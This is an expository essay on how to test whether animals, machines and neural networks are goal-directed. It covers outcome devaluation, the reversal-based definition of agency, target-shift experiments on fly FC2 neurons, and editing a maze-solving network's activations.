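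The first criterion concerns the difference between the chance of getting food if the animal acts and the chance if it doesn't. Suppose a rat gets a pellet on 10 per cent of its lever presses and never otherwise, so the difference is 10 points. If an experimenter then gives pellets just as often when the rat does not press, the difference falls to zero. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, a review of the brain areas involved, calls this contingency degradation and reports that animals press less after it. A full reversal makes the difference −10 points, so that pressing now prevents the pellets. According to *The three principles of action*, a rat pressing out of habit will continue, and one whose pressing is goal-directed will stop.

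Outcome devaluation tests the second criterion. In a typical experiment, a rat learns that pressing a lever brings pellets and pulling a chain brings sugar solution. The experimenter then lets it eat pellets until it has had enough and offers it both the lever and the chain. A rat sensitive to the outcome's value pulls the chain more and presses the lever less.

The second action controls for the possibility that a full rat presses the lever less simply because it is sluggish. The experimenter also gives no food during the test, a precaution that *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* describes for both kinds of test. If pellets kept arriving, the rat could learn during the test that pressing now leads to something unappealing, and even a habit would fade. Without them, the rat has to combine what it learned earlier,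 that the lever brings pellets, with its present lack of interest in pellets. Psychologists leave out the feedback for the same reason when they run a version with infants, according to *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development*.

A rule such as "press when the lever is in view" cannot pass this test, because the lever looks the same before and after the meal. Dickinson argues that rats meet both criteria.

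Hershberger's chicks seem to fail the first criterion, but the philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks did get food on roughly 30 per cent of trials, which might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching the cup leads to food. Heyes and Dickinson (1995) replied in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* by describing a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming. Pecking the signal then began to cancel the food. The pigeon pecked, got nothing and gradually stopped. Food then followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

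The food that brought back the pecking had come on trials when the pigeon didn't peck, so those trials should have weakened any belief that pecking produced food. This is a good argument about the pigeon, and it fits the chicks whose performance rose and then fell, although Hershberger explained their decline by a conflict between approaching the tape and approaching the cup. The argument applies less clearly to the chicks whose whole surroundings moved, because half of them hardly ever succeeded and so had little to learn from.

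Heyes and Dickinson accept that a failed test can mislead. Rats that learned to work for sugar solution while hungry may not change their behaviour when an experimenter makes them thirsty instead, which would suggest a habit. But Dickinson and G. R. Dawson had found that the behaviour does change if the rats have previously consumed the sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, making the rats thirsty had not changed what they wanted.

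Okasha thinks the first criterion is too strict. Learning how a reward depends on an action is useful for reasoning of the form "if I do this, I will get that", but he argues that an animal could act on belief-like and desire-like states without being able to learn this. He prefers to ask whether behaviour is so flexible and complex that it can't feasibly be explained without such states, though he admits that this is vaguer.

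Detour tests may also be easier for a fixed rule to pass. Okasha's example is *Portia*, a spider that hunts other spiders and makes detours on which it loses sight of its prey. It scans the terrain first and looks as if it is planning a route, but experiments showed that it chooses which way to move based on whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision. Heyes and Dickinson insist on unusual conditions because evolution has already fitted such rules to normal ones, where following a rule will look like following a plan.

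Passing both tests does not show which mechanism produces the behaviour. *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* (de Wit and Dickinson, 2009) argues that learned associations can capture the psychology of beliefs and desires. For example, the thought of a pellet may call to mind the action that produced pellets before. A rat that does this has a link between outcome and action, which the chasing chicks apparently lacked, but it need not use reasoning to choose the lever.

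### Agents that would adapt their policy

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns the reversal test into a definition. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can block the water as well as a valve, but the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. A profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

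Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can choose left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, 0.3. In general, the advantage of choosing right is

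(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

If p falls to 0.25, so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way, the advantage of choosing right changes from +0.4 to −0.4, and an agent should start choosing left. Moving the cheese by changing q to 0.1 has the same effect. If both change, choosing right is best again, so a mouse that keeps choosing right without adapting will appear to have adapted.

The mouse must also have a chance to learn that the effect of its action has changed. Kenton and colleagues distinguish between a change that lasts through many repetitions, so that the mouse can learn from earlier rounds, and a change made in a single round after learning is over. Only the first kind shows whether a system adapts. This partly answers the objection that a system can have a goal but no time to relearn. For example, a cyclist on a bicycle with reversed steering falls off at once even though she wants to stay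 upright. Hershberger made the same point about systems that can reorganise themselves when their feedback fails, writing that his chicks might eventually have done so if they did not die first.

More time does not help an animal that cannot relearn, such as the newt. A frog or newt that hunts well for years but cannot cope with an inverted eye fails Kenton and colleagues' test as completely as a thermostat does. The failure shows only that the animal's goal, if it has one, does not influence how its retina connects to its movements, though one can still say that the newt is not an agent in this sense.

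Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to a thermostat in the same way. If someone changes the heater so that it cools, the existing thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, a policy trained by reward is usually frozen and would adapt only after retraining, so they count the training process as the agent and, in general, not the policy. For example, the blind agents that learned to follow walls trained in houses where "turn left" always meant left. If someone swapped their turns, their position readings might reveal the swap, but their training had not rewarded them for responding to it.

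If we count the process that created a system, the answer depends on where the observer draws the boundary. A plumber who picks a rock to fit a pipe would pick a bigger rock for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber together pass the test. Bacteria and their evolution may also pass together, since adding two amino acids was enough to invert the receptor's response and selection could favour whichever sign worked. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. That seems right about where the fit between means and end comes from, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what a thermostat is doing now. The narrow boundary, which leaves out the creation process, is the useful one for that question.

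Observing normal behaviour is not enough to identify an agent. The measure of Orseau and colleagues, which compares whether a goal or a rule gives the shorter description, uses only what a system actually does, so it could classify the rock as an agent. The reversal test examines what the system would do if things were different, so the rock's good fit to its pipe no longer counts as evidence that it is an agent.

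### Rules that find the sign for themselves

Some simple rules still work after a reversal, however, because they don't assume which direction an action will move the system. A robot can climb a scent gradient by taking a step, continuing in the same direction if the scent gets stronger, and turning back if it gets weaker. If someone swaps the wires to its motors, so that "forward" drives it backward, it goes the wrong way for one step and then corrects itself. It stores only the last scent reading, with no position or reference value.

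The ordinary *E. coli* cell would also pass this reversal test. If its flagella pushed it backward on every run, it would still prolong the runs on which the attractant increased, since it never chooses their direction. It fails when the receptor is inverted because that changes which runs it prolongs. Whether a bacterium passes therefore depends on which effect the experimenter inverts.

Engineers use a continuous version of the robot's rule, extremum seeking, to adjust a setting θ until a measured quantity f(θ) is as large as possible. The controller adds a small wobble to the setting, a sin(ωt), which changes the measurement by about a f′(θ) sin(ωt), where f′ is the slope of f. It then multiplies the measurement by sin(ωt), and over many cycles the product averages

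a f′(θ)/2

The controller moves θ in proportion to this average, so it climbs the slope. If someone inverts the control knob, the slope and the average both change sign, and the controller moves θ in the opposite direction.

Holding a quantity at a fixed value is harder if the controller may be connected the wrong way round. In 1983 the mathematician Roger Nussbaum gave a rule that works for simple systems. If e is the error, the control signal is

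u = n² cos(n) e, with dn/dt = e²

While there is an error, n keeps growing, and the factor n² cos(n) swings between larger and larger positive and negative values. Eventually it has the right sign and enough strength for long enough to remove the error, and n stops changing. A heated room could become alarmingly hot or cold first, but the rule would work with either wiring.

These controllers do what the chicks could not do in a hundred trials, and each is a fixed law with a small memory. Whether they meet Kenton and colleagues' definition depends on what the observer calls the policy. The policy adapts if it is the current link between error and action, whose sign changes, but not if it is the whole law, including the update of n. The same choice arises with an artificial agent trained on controls that are sometimes inverted, because it could learn to test the controls first and then pass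 with its weights frozen.

None of these systems needs an explicit target to pass. In extremum seeking, the end state is wherever f is largest, and in Nussbaum's rule the error could come either from a thermometer and a memory chip or from a material whose properties fix the resting temperature.

### Which outcome the action serves

A system that passes a reversal test is sensitive to some consequence of its actions, but the test does not show which one. Suppose the mouse on the ice switches from right to left when p falls from 0.75 to 0.25. It may be after the cheese, or it may prefer the right-hand square for another reason, perhaps because it is darker there. Either kind of mouse should switch, because it now has to aim left to end up on the right. To tell them apart, the experimenter can keep p at 0.75 and move the cheese to the left-hand square. A mouse that is after the cheese will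 then choose left, and one that prefers the right-hand square will still choose right.

Kenton and colleagues use this kind of comparison in their method. The experimenter lists the variables in the situation, changes how each one works, and records which changes alter the decision rule. Under suitable assumptions, an algorithm can then infer which variables are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve. An objective that the experimenter did not think to list, such as the darkness of the square, will not appear in the results.

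Outcome devaluation also narrows the candidates. If the mouse eats cheese until it is full and then stops heading for the cheese, though it will still work for water, its choice depended on how much it valued the cheese. But feeding the mouse also changes its hunger, its activity and much else.

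## Tests that move the target and leave the rule alone

In a target-shift test, the experimenter changes only the suspected target inside the system and checks whether the end state changes to match. This test is more precise than feeding a mouse until it is full. A system passes if it meets four conditions.

1. Someone can change a variable inside the system without changing its other parts.
2. The end state moves to match the variable's new value.
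3. The rule that uses the variable stays the same.
4. The system also succeeds with values it has never had before, from different starting points and after disturbances.

The last condition excludes systems that only choose among stored routines. Suppose a toy robot has ten recorded routes and a switch with ten positions. Turning the switch from 3 to 7 sends the robot to a different place, but the robot can't reach places between its recorded destinations or get around a chair in its way.

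In a target-shift test, the end state moves while the surroundings stay the same. This is easy to confuse with moving the thing that the system approaches, which changes the signal that steers it. Any gradient follower responds to that change. A moth follows a lamp carried across a dark room, *E. coli* gathers at the new location of an attractant source, and the oil droplet in its maze does the same.

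### A dial, a pair of coordinates and a choice of hand

Turning the dial of the on-off thermostat from 20 to 22 °C raises both switching points by two degrees, so the room now cycles between 21.5 and 22.5 °C. The rule is the same, and it works at settings that nobody has tried. At a setting of 50 °C, the 4,000 W heater would be too weak to heat the room that far, but the target would still have moved.

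The Bug robots pass even more clearly, because they are proven to reach any reachable goal, whatever its coordinates. Moving a flag that marks the goal has no effect unless someone also changes the robot's goal coordinates.

The right-hand robot also has an internal variable, the hand it keeps on the wall, and changing it can change the end state. In the small building without the partition, a robot that starts on the south tile facing west circles the pillar forever. If someone switches it to the left hand, it follows the outer wall and leaves by the door. But a robot that starts on the north tile facing west does the opposite, leaving with its right hand on the wall and circling with its left. So neither of the variable's two values stands for "leave" or "circle".

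Pledge's rule is different because it stores an explicit target, which is a direction rather than a place. If someone changes the stored direction from north to east, the turtle crosses the cluttered room to the east wall, counting its turns as before.

### Can anyone rename a parameter as a reference?

A sceptic can object that every system has some number that someone could change, and that we could call that number a reference. The constant heater's power setting seems to qualify. Raising it from 1,500 to 1,700 W warms the room from 20 to 22 °C on the mild day without changing the rule "give the power on the setting".

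The difference appears when the weather changes. In the table, each device is turned up so that the room reaches 22 °C when it is 5 °C outside. The proportional thermostat, the box with the memory chip, gives 400 W for each degree of error.

| Device and new setting | Room with 5 °C outside | Room with −5 °C outside |
|---|---|---|
| Constant heater, 1,700 W | 22 °C | 12 °C |
| Proportional thermostat, reference 26.25 °C | 22 °C | 20 °C |
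| On-off thermostat, dial at 22 °C | cycles around 22 °C | cycles around 22 °C |
| Integral controller, reference 22 °C | 22 °C | 22 °C |

The constant heater's setting determines how far the room is above the outside temperature, not how warm it is. For the proportional thermostat with reference r, the final temperature is

T = 0.8r + 0.2T_out

so the end state follows the reference for the most part, and the weather a little. With integral control it is simply T = r. How well a variable serves as a target is therefore partly a matter of degree. The more the end state depends on the variable and the less on everything else, the less the name "reference" is a matter of taste.

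The sceptic still has a good point about proportional control. Suppose someone puts a 1,000 W heater in the corner of the room and leaves the thermostat alone. The two together supply

400(23.75 − T) + 1,000 = 400(26.25 − T)

watts, exactly as if someone had raised the reference to 26.25 °C. The room can't tell us which happened, but a power meter on the thermostat's own heater can. With the higher reference, that heater gives 1,700 W when the room is at 22 °C, and with the extra heater in the corner it gives only 700.

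A faulty thermometer is harder to detect. If it reads 2.5 degrees too low, the controller behaves exactly as if the reference were 2.5 degrees higher, and the power meter shows the same 1,700 W. Telling the two apart requires checking the thermometer against another one. Similarly, if an experimenter changes an internal signal in a brain or neural network and the end state moves, the experimenter may have changed what the system senses rather than what it aims for.

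The reply to the sceptic is that a parameter counts as a reference if it can be changed separately from the rest of the rule and works over a range of values and conditions. The ceramic heater failed the first condition because changing its composition would normally change its slope as well. If a manufacturer found a family of ceramics that differed only in their resting temperature, swapping one for another would change the room's temperature just as turning a dial does. The difference between the ceramic and the chip would then be small, and it seems right to concede that.

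### Preferred values in living things

Living things have no labelled control for setting a target. *E. coli* swims to the same intermediate pH from either side of it in an acidity gradient. Yang and Sourjik (2012), in *Opposite responses by different chemoreceptors set a tunable preference point*, traced this to the cell's two main receptors, Tar and Tsr, which respond to pH in opposite ways. According to *Collective responses of bacteria to a local source of conflicting effectors*, mutants without Tar avoid acid, mutants without Tsr swim towards it even at about pH 5, and mutants without either receptor do not respond.

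A simple model with invented numbers shows how two opposing responses can produce a preferred value. Let f be the share of Tsr among the two receptors. Tsr pushes the cell towards higher pH with a strength of f(9 − pH), and Tar pushes it towards lower pH with a strength of (1 − f)(pH − 5). The net push is then

(5 + 4f) − pH

This looks like a proportional thermostat with a reference of 5 + 4f, where f is Tsr's share of the two receptors. With equal numbers of the two, the cells gather at pH 7, and if Tsr's share falls to 40 per cent, they gather at 6.6. The two responses cancel at pH 7 in the first case, and no part of the cell stores that value. More detailed models work the same way. *Behaviors and Strategies of Bacterial Navigation in Chemical and Nonchemical Gradients* treats the preferred pH as a balance between the two receptors, and Hu and Tu (2013), in *Precision Sensing by Two Opposing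 Gradient Sensors*, modelled how this balance lets the cell find its preferred pH with the machinery it uses to climb gradients.

The receptor ratio is not clearly an explicit target, because it affects several preferences at once. In the simple model, changing it moves the end state and leaves the form of the rule alone. But Yoney and Salman (2015), in *Precision and Variability in Bacterial Temperature Sensing*, linked the ratio quantitatively to the temperature that cells favour, and it also determines which of two competing attractants cells prefer. Yang and Sourjik found that the preferred pH changes with cell density. The receptor ratio also changes with density, which is probably at least part of the reason.

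The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* comes closer to passing because its preferred value depends on memory. In 1975 Edward Hedgecock and Richard Russell reported that worms raised with food at one temperature later moved towards that temperature on a plate that was warmer at one end. In 2013 Hirofumi Kunitomo and colleagues found that worms also move up or down a salt gradient towards the concentration at which they last fed, but move away from that concentration if they went hungry there. The worm can therefore approach or avoid the same remembered concentration, which suggests that it stores the value separately from the direction of its response.

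Experience can shift the temperature or salt level a worm remembers across a range, and the worm then moves toward the new value from above or below. But hours at a different level of either also change the worm's growth and metabolism, so these experiments do not change the remembered value alone. To do that, an experimenter would have to alter the memory directly.

Fever seems to shift the reference without changing the rule. During an infection, chemical signals act on the hypothalamus, and a person whose temperature is 37 °C feels cold and shivers until it reaches, say, 39 °C. The body then resists both cooling and further warming. When the fever breaks, the person sweats until they are back at 37 °C. In the 1970s Matthew Kluger and colleagues found that desert iguanas, which control their temperature mainly by moving about, chose warmer places after being injected with bacteria. Exercise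 can also raise a person's temperature, but then the body sweats to bring it back down.

Physiologists disagree about whether body temperature has a single reference to shift. In 2007 Andrej Romanovsky argued that shivering, sweating and blood flow in the skin each belong to a loop with its own threshold, and that body temperature settles where these loops balance. Suppose that shivering starts below 36.5 °C and sweating above 37.2 °C. If both thresholds depended on one reference, they would always move together, as they roughly do in a fever. But general anaesthetics lower the threshold for shivering by several degrees and slightly raise the one for sweating. To explain this with a single reference, we would have to assume that the drugs both widen the band between the thresholds and lower the reference, because the middle of the band also falls. Separate thresholds explain the same facts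 without a reference, much as two limits did in the dual intervention point model of body weight.

### A goal direction in the brain of a fly

The strongest biological case comes from the fruit fly *Drosophila*, which can walk in a seemingly arbitrary direction relative to a distant landmark, such as the sun, for hundreds of body lengths. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* by fixing flies in place above a small ball floating on air. As a fly walked, it turned the ball, and a bright bar on the screen around the fly moved as the sun would have.

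EPG neurons work as the fly's compass. The position of a patch of activity among them corresponds to the fly's heading. FC2 neurons have a similar patch, in a part of the brain called the fan-shaped body. To find out what this patch tracks, the experimenters suddenly moved the bar by 90 degrees, held it still for two seconds and then gave control back to the fly, which typically turned back to its old course. Before the fly turned back, the EPG patch shifted by about 90 degrees, while the FC2 patch on average stayed where it was. The FC2 patch therefore corresponded to the course to which the fly would return, not the direction it was facing.

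This comparison used only 7 per cent of the trials, mainly because the experimenters counted a trial only if the fly had been on a steady course and went back to it. When they dropped these two requirements, 59 per cent of trials qualified, and the results were generally the same.

The experimenters then moved the target. They gave the FC2 neurons a light-sensitive protein so that a laser could activate them, and aimed the laser at one of two sites about half the width of the fan-shaped body apart. If the position of the patch sets the course, the two sites should produce nearly opposite courses. In each recording, they stimulated each site five times for 30 seconds, alternating between the sites, with a minute between stimulations. In 16 flies, the two courses differed by 166 degrees on average, close to the 173 degrees expected from the laser's exact positions. In ten control flies without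 the protein, the headings during the two kinds of stimulation overlapped more, and the difference between them did not tend towards the expected value.

The course that went with a given site differed from fly to fly. This was expected because each fly's compass has its own offset from the bar, so the same bar position corresponds to a different compass heading in each fly.

FC2 and EPG neurons both connect to PFL3 neurons, which drive turns. In a simpler experiment, the experimenters activated PFL3 neurons on one side for two seconds, and the fly usually turned toward that side. This changed the turn itself, which is the rule's output. When they activated FC2 neurons instead, flies tended to settle on one heading, and they took longer to reach it when they started further away.

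Mussells Pires and colleagues also worked out how the PFL3 neurons could compare heading and goal. They modelled the firing rate of each neuron as

f(cos(H − H_pref) + d cos(G − G_pref))

where H is the fly's heading and G its goal direction, H_pref and G_pref are the heading and goal to which that neuron responds most, d is the relative strength of the goal signal, and f is a curve fitted to recordings from real neurons. There are 24 PFL3 neurons, in 12 pairs, each with one neuron for left turns and one for right turns. The two neurons in a pair share a preferred goal, but their preferred headings lie on either side of it, say by an angle δ. The fly turns right if the right-turn neurons fire more in total, and left if the left-turn neurons do.

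Replacing the measured curve f with a simple square makes the sum easy to work out. The parts that depend only on H or only on G add up to the same total on both sides. With angles measured clockwise, the right total minus the left total is then

−24 d sin(δ) sin(H − G)

If the fly is heading to the left of its goal, H − G is negative, the whole expression is positive, and the fly turns right. The expression depends only on the difference between heading and goal, so the same rule works for every goal, just as 400(r − T) works for every reference r. If the neurons added their two inputs linearly, the totals would be equal and the fly would get no steering signal.

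The signal is strongest when the fly is 90 degrees off course, and it vanishes when the fly faces exactly the wrong way. Another group of neurons, PFL2, seems to help in that case. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024) studied both groups in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* and found that PFL2 activity makes the fly turn faster and walk more slowly when it is far off course.

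The stimulation experiment comes close to meeting all four conditions. The experimenters stimulated only two sites per fly, a small sample of the possible directions, though flies can hold many more. In another experiment by Mussells Pires and colleagues, flies walked into a wind that the experimenters then switched off, and some later returned to all six wind directions tested. Stimulation also worked less well if the fly had been standing still. The experimenters could not analyse what the flies did between stimulations, because even the weak laser light used for imaging may have activated the neurons. So it is unclear whether an imposed course lasts once the laser moves away.

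FC2 neurons may also only pass on a goal that the brain stores elsewhere. The patch sometimes drifted while the fly's longer-term course seemed unchanged, and Mussells Pires and colleagues suggest that the memory could lie in the strength of the connections to these neurons. This does not weaken the case for an explicit target. A thermostat's dial may set a voltage that the comparing circuit reads, and changing that voltage moves the reference even if the dial still points to 20.

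The same neurons also contribute to a quite different task. In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* (Siliciano, Minni and colleagues, 2026), flies walked in the dark along a virtual corridor of vinegar scent, with a steady wind as a directional cue. They followed the edge of the corridor, repeatedly leaving it and coming back. Some strayed hundreds of millimetres into clean air and returned on a fairly direct path. When a fly was outside the corridor, its patch of FC2 activity began to point towards the edge several seconds before the fly turned that way. Silencing the FC2 neurons made successful returns rarer.

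When the experimenters removed the scent while a fly was outside, the fly kept walking in the direction that had previously brought it back, well past where the edge had been. Like Pledge's turtle, it had stored a direction and not a position. Experience could also change that direction. After following a corridor that slanted one way, flies rarely managed to follow a second part that slanted the other way. The experimenters then released scent whenever a fly happened to walk in the direction needed for the second part, and one such session improved its tracking. This is a weaker test than the laser because experience changed the target, but the fly still had to use the new direction competently.

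Ants may have a similar arrangement. In *Updating an allocentric goal from lateralised egocentric visual memories*, Wystrach, Le Moël and colleagues (2026) concluded from field experiments that recognising a familiar view updates an ant's goal direction rather than directly producing a turn.

### Editing a maze-solving network

In 2023 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried the test on a small neural network trained to move a cartoon mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right-hand corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, so the network had learned at least two tendencies.

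The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a grid of numbers that roughly matches the layout of the maze. By writing a high number elsewhere on the grid, without changing the picture of the maze, they could often draw the mouse towards the matching place in the maze. Changing a single number was sometimes enough. Their control was partial because the information about the cheese was spread over several channels and the corner still attracted the mouse.

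This was an early demonstration that an edit inside a learned policy can redirect an agent without retraining it. It is weaker evidence for an explicit target than the fly experiment because the edited channels tracked visible cheese. Writing a new position into them may only make the network register cheese where there is none, and moving the real cheese would also have redirected the mouse. In the fly, jumping the bar separated the goal from the heading, and no scent or food marked the goal direction. A comparable test on the network would need a case in which the mouse heads for one place while it sees the cheese in another, so that an experimenter could edit the destination without changing the perceived cheese.

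Rajcic and Søgaard would object to the search itself, since they doubt that goals have identifiable locations inside a network. They tried and failed to read a network's task from its weights. They also criticise a 2024 proposal by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, who trained classifiers on the internal activity of networks that had learned from either sparse or frequent rewards, and took the sparse-reward networks to be more goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that a classifier that works on one system may fail on another with the same goal.

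This is a good objection to a universal goal detector, but a target-shift test doesn't need one. An experimenter can look for the relevant variable in one system at a time, as in the fly, where the same site produced a different course in each animal. The test can also come out negative. In the networks that Rajcic and Søgaard trained, training fixed each task and built it into all the weights. If nobody can change a network's task without retraining the whole network, it has no explicit target, however well it performs.

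### How an action starts, corrects itself and stops

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, argue that a goal need not be encoded anywhere. They describe goals as transient attractors, states that behaviour tends towards for a while and that stop attracting it once the agent has reached them. They reject the simpler idea that any attractor is a goal, because then whatever state a system ended in would count as its goal. The system could never fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die.

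Barandiaran and Rama's criteria cover the whole course of an action. The action has to be directed at the goal from the start. Someone who finds a 50-euro note in the street was not walking there to find it, although bending down to pick it up is directed at the note. Once under way, the action has to compensate for disturbances and switch to another method if something blocks it. These two requirements are close to persistence and plasticity. They add requirements for the ending. After a success, the agent should stop and turn to something else. After a failure, it should adjust and try again, try a different method, or give up and pursue another goal that serves the same larger purpose. In their example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale, looks in the fridge and the pantry, tries a shop and finally gets some at a café.

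Most fixed feedback rules fail tests of whether they stop when they should. A thermostat never finishes, and the right-hand robot walks out through the door and comes back in. The thermostat with the reversed heater keeps cooling a room that is already too cold, and Barandiaran and Rama count this kind of blind repetition as evidence against a goal. Bug1 does better, since it stops when it reaches its goal or finds that the goal is unreachable. Barandiaran and Rama would not accept this as enough, since a robot may halt simply because its instructions have run out, and failing to reach the goal has no further consequences for it.

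Suppose someone gives Bug1 a ranked list of places, with a substitute for each. The robot moves on to the next place after each success and switches to the substitute when it can't reach a place. It now starts, corrects and ends its journeys much as Barandiaran and Rama require, and its rule is still fixed. They could answer that the robot's goals come from its designer, whereas an animal's goals help to maintain the animal's own web of habits. This difference is real, but an observer could not establish it by watching how an action starts and stops.

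Their main case, an error that infants make, is also useful for target-shift tests. An experimenter hides a toy several times in place A, and an infant between 8 and 12 months old finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant searches at A again. The toy has moved but the end state has not, just as a Bug robot still goes to the same place when someone moves the flag but not the robot's coordinates. The error could be taken as evidence that the infant has stored A as a target.

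Another experiment makes this doubtful. If the infant moves to the other side of the table after the first trials, A and B swap sides from its point of view. It now searches correctly at B because it keeps reaching to the same side as before, such as its left. The infant apparently repeats a direction relative to its own body rather than returning to a place. Barandiaran and Rama explain the error as a conflict between the habit formed on the earlier trials and the weaker, more recent pull of the toy at B.

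Barandiaran and Rama have better evidence than the search itself that the infant was after the toy. Infants look more at the people around them right after a failed search, and psychologists have told the two researchers that some infants go straight from A to B. A robot with the wrong coordinates would stop at A as if it had succeeded.
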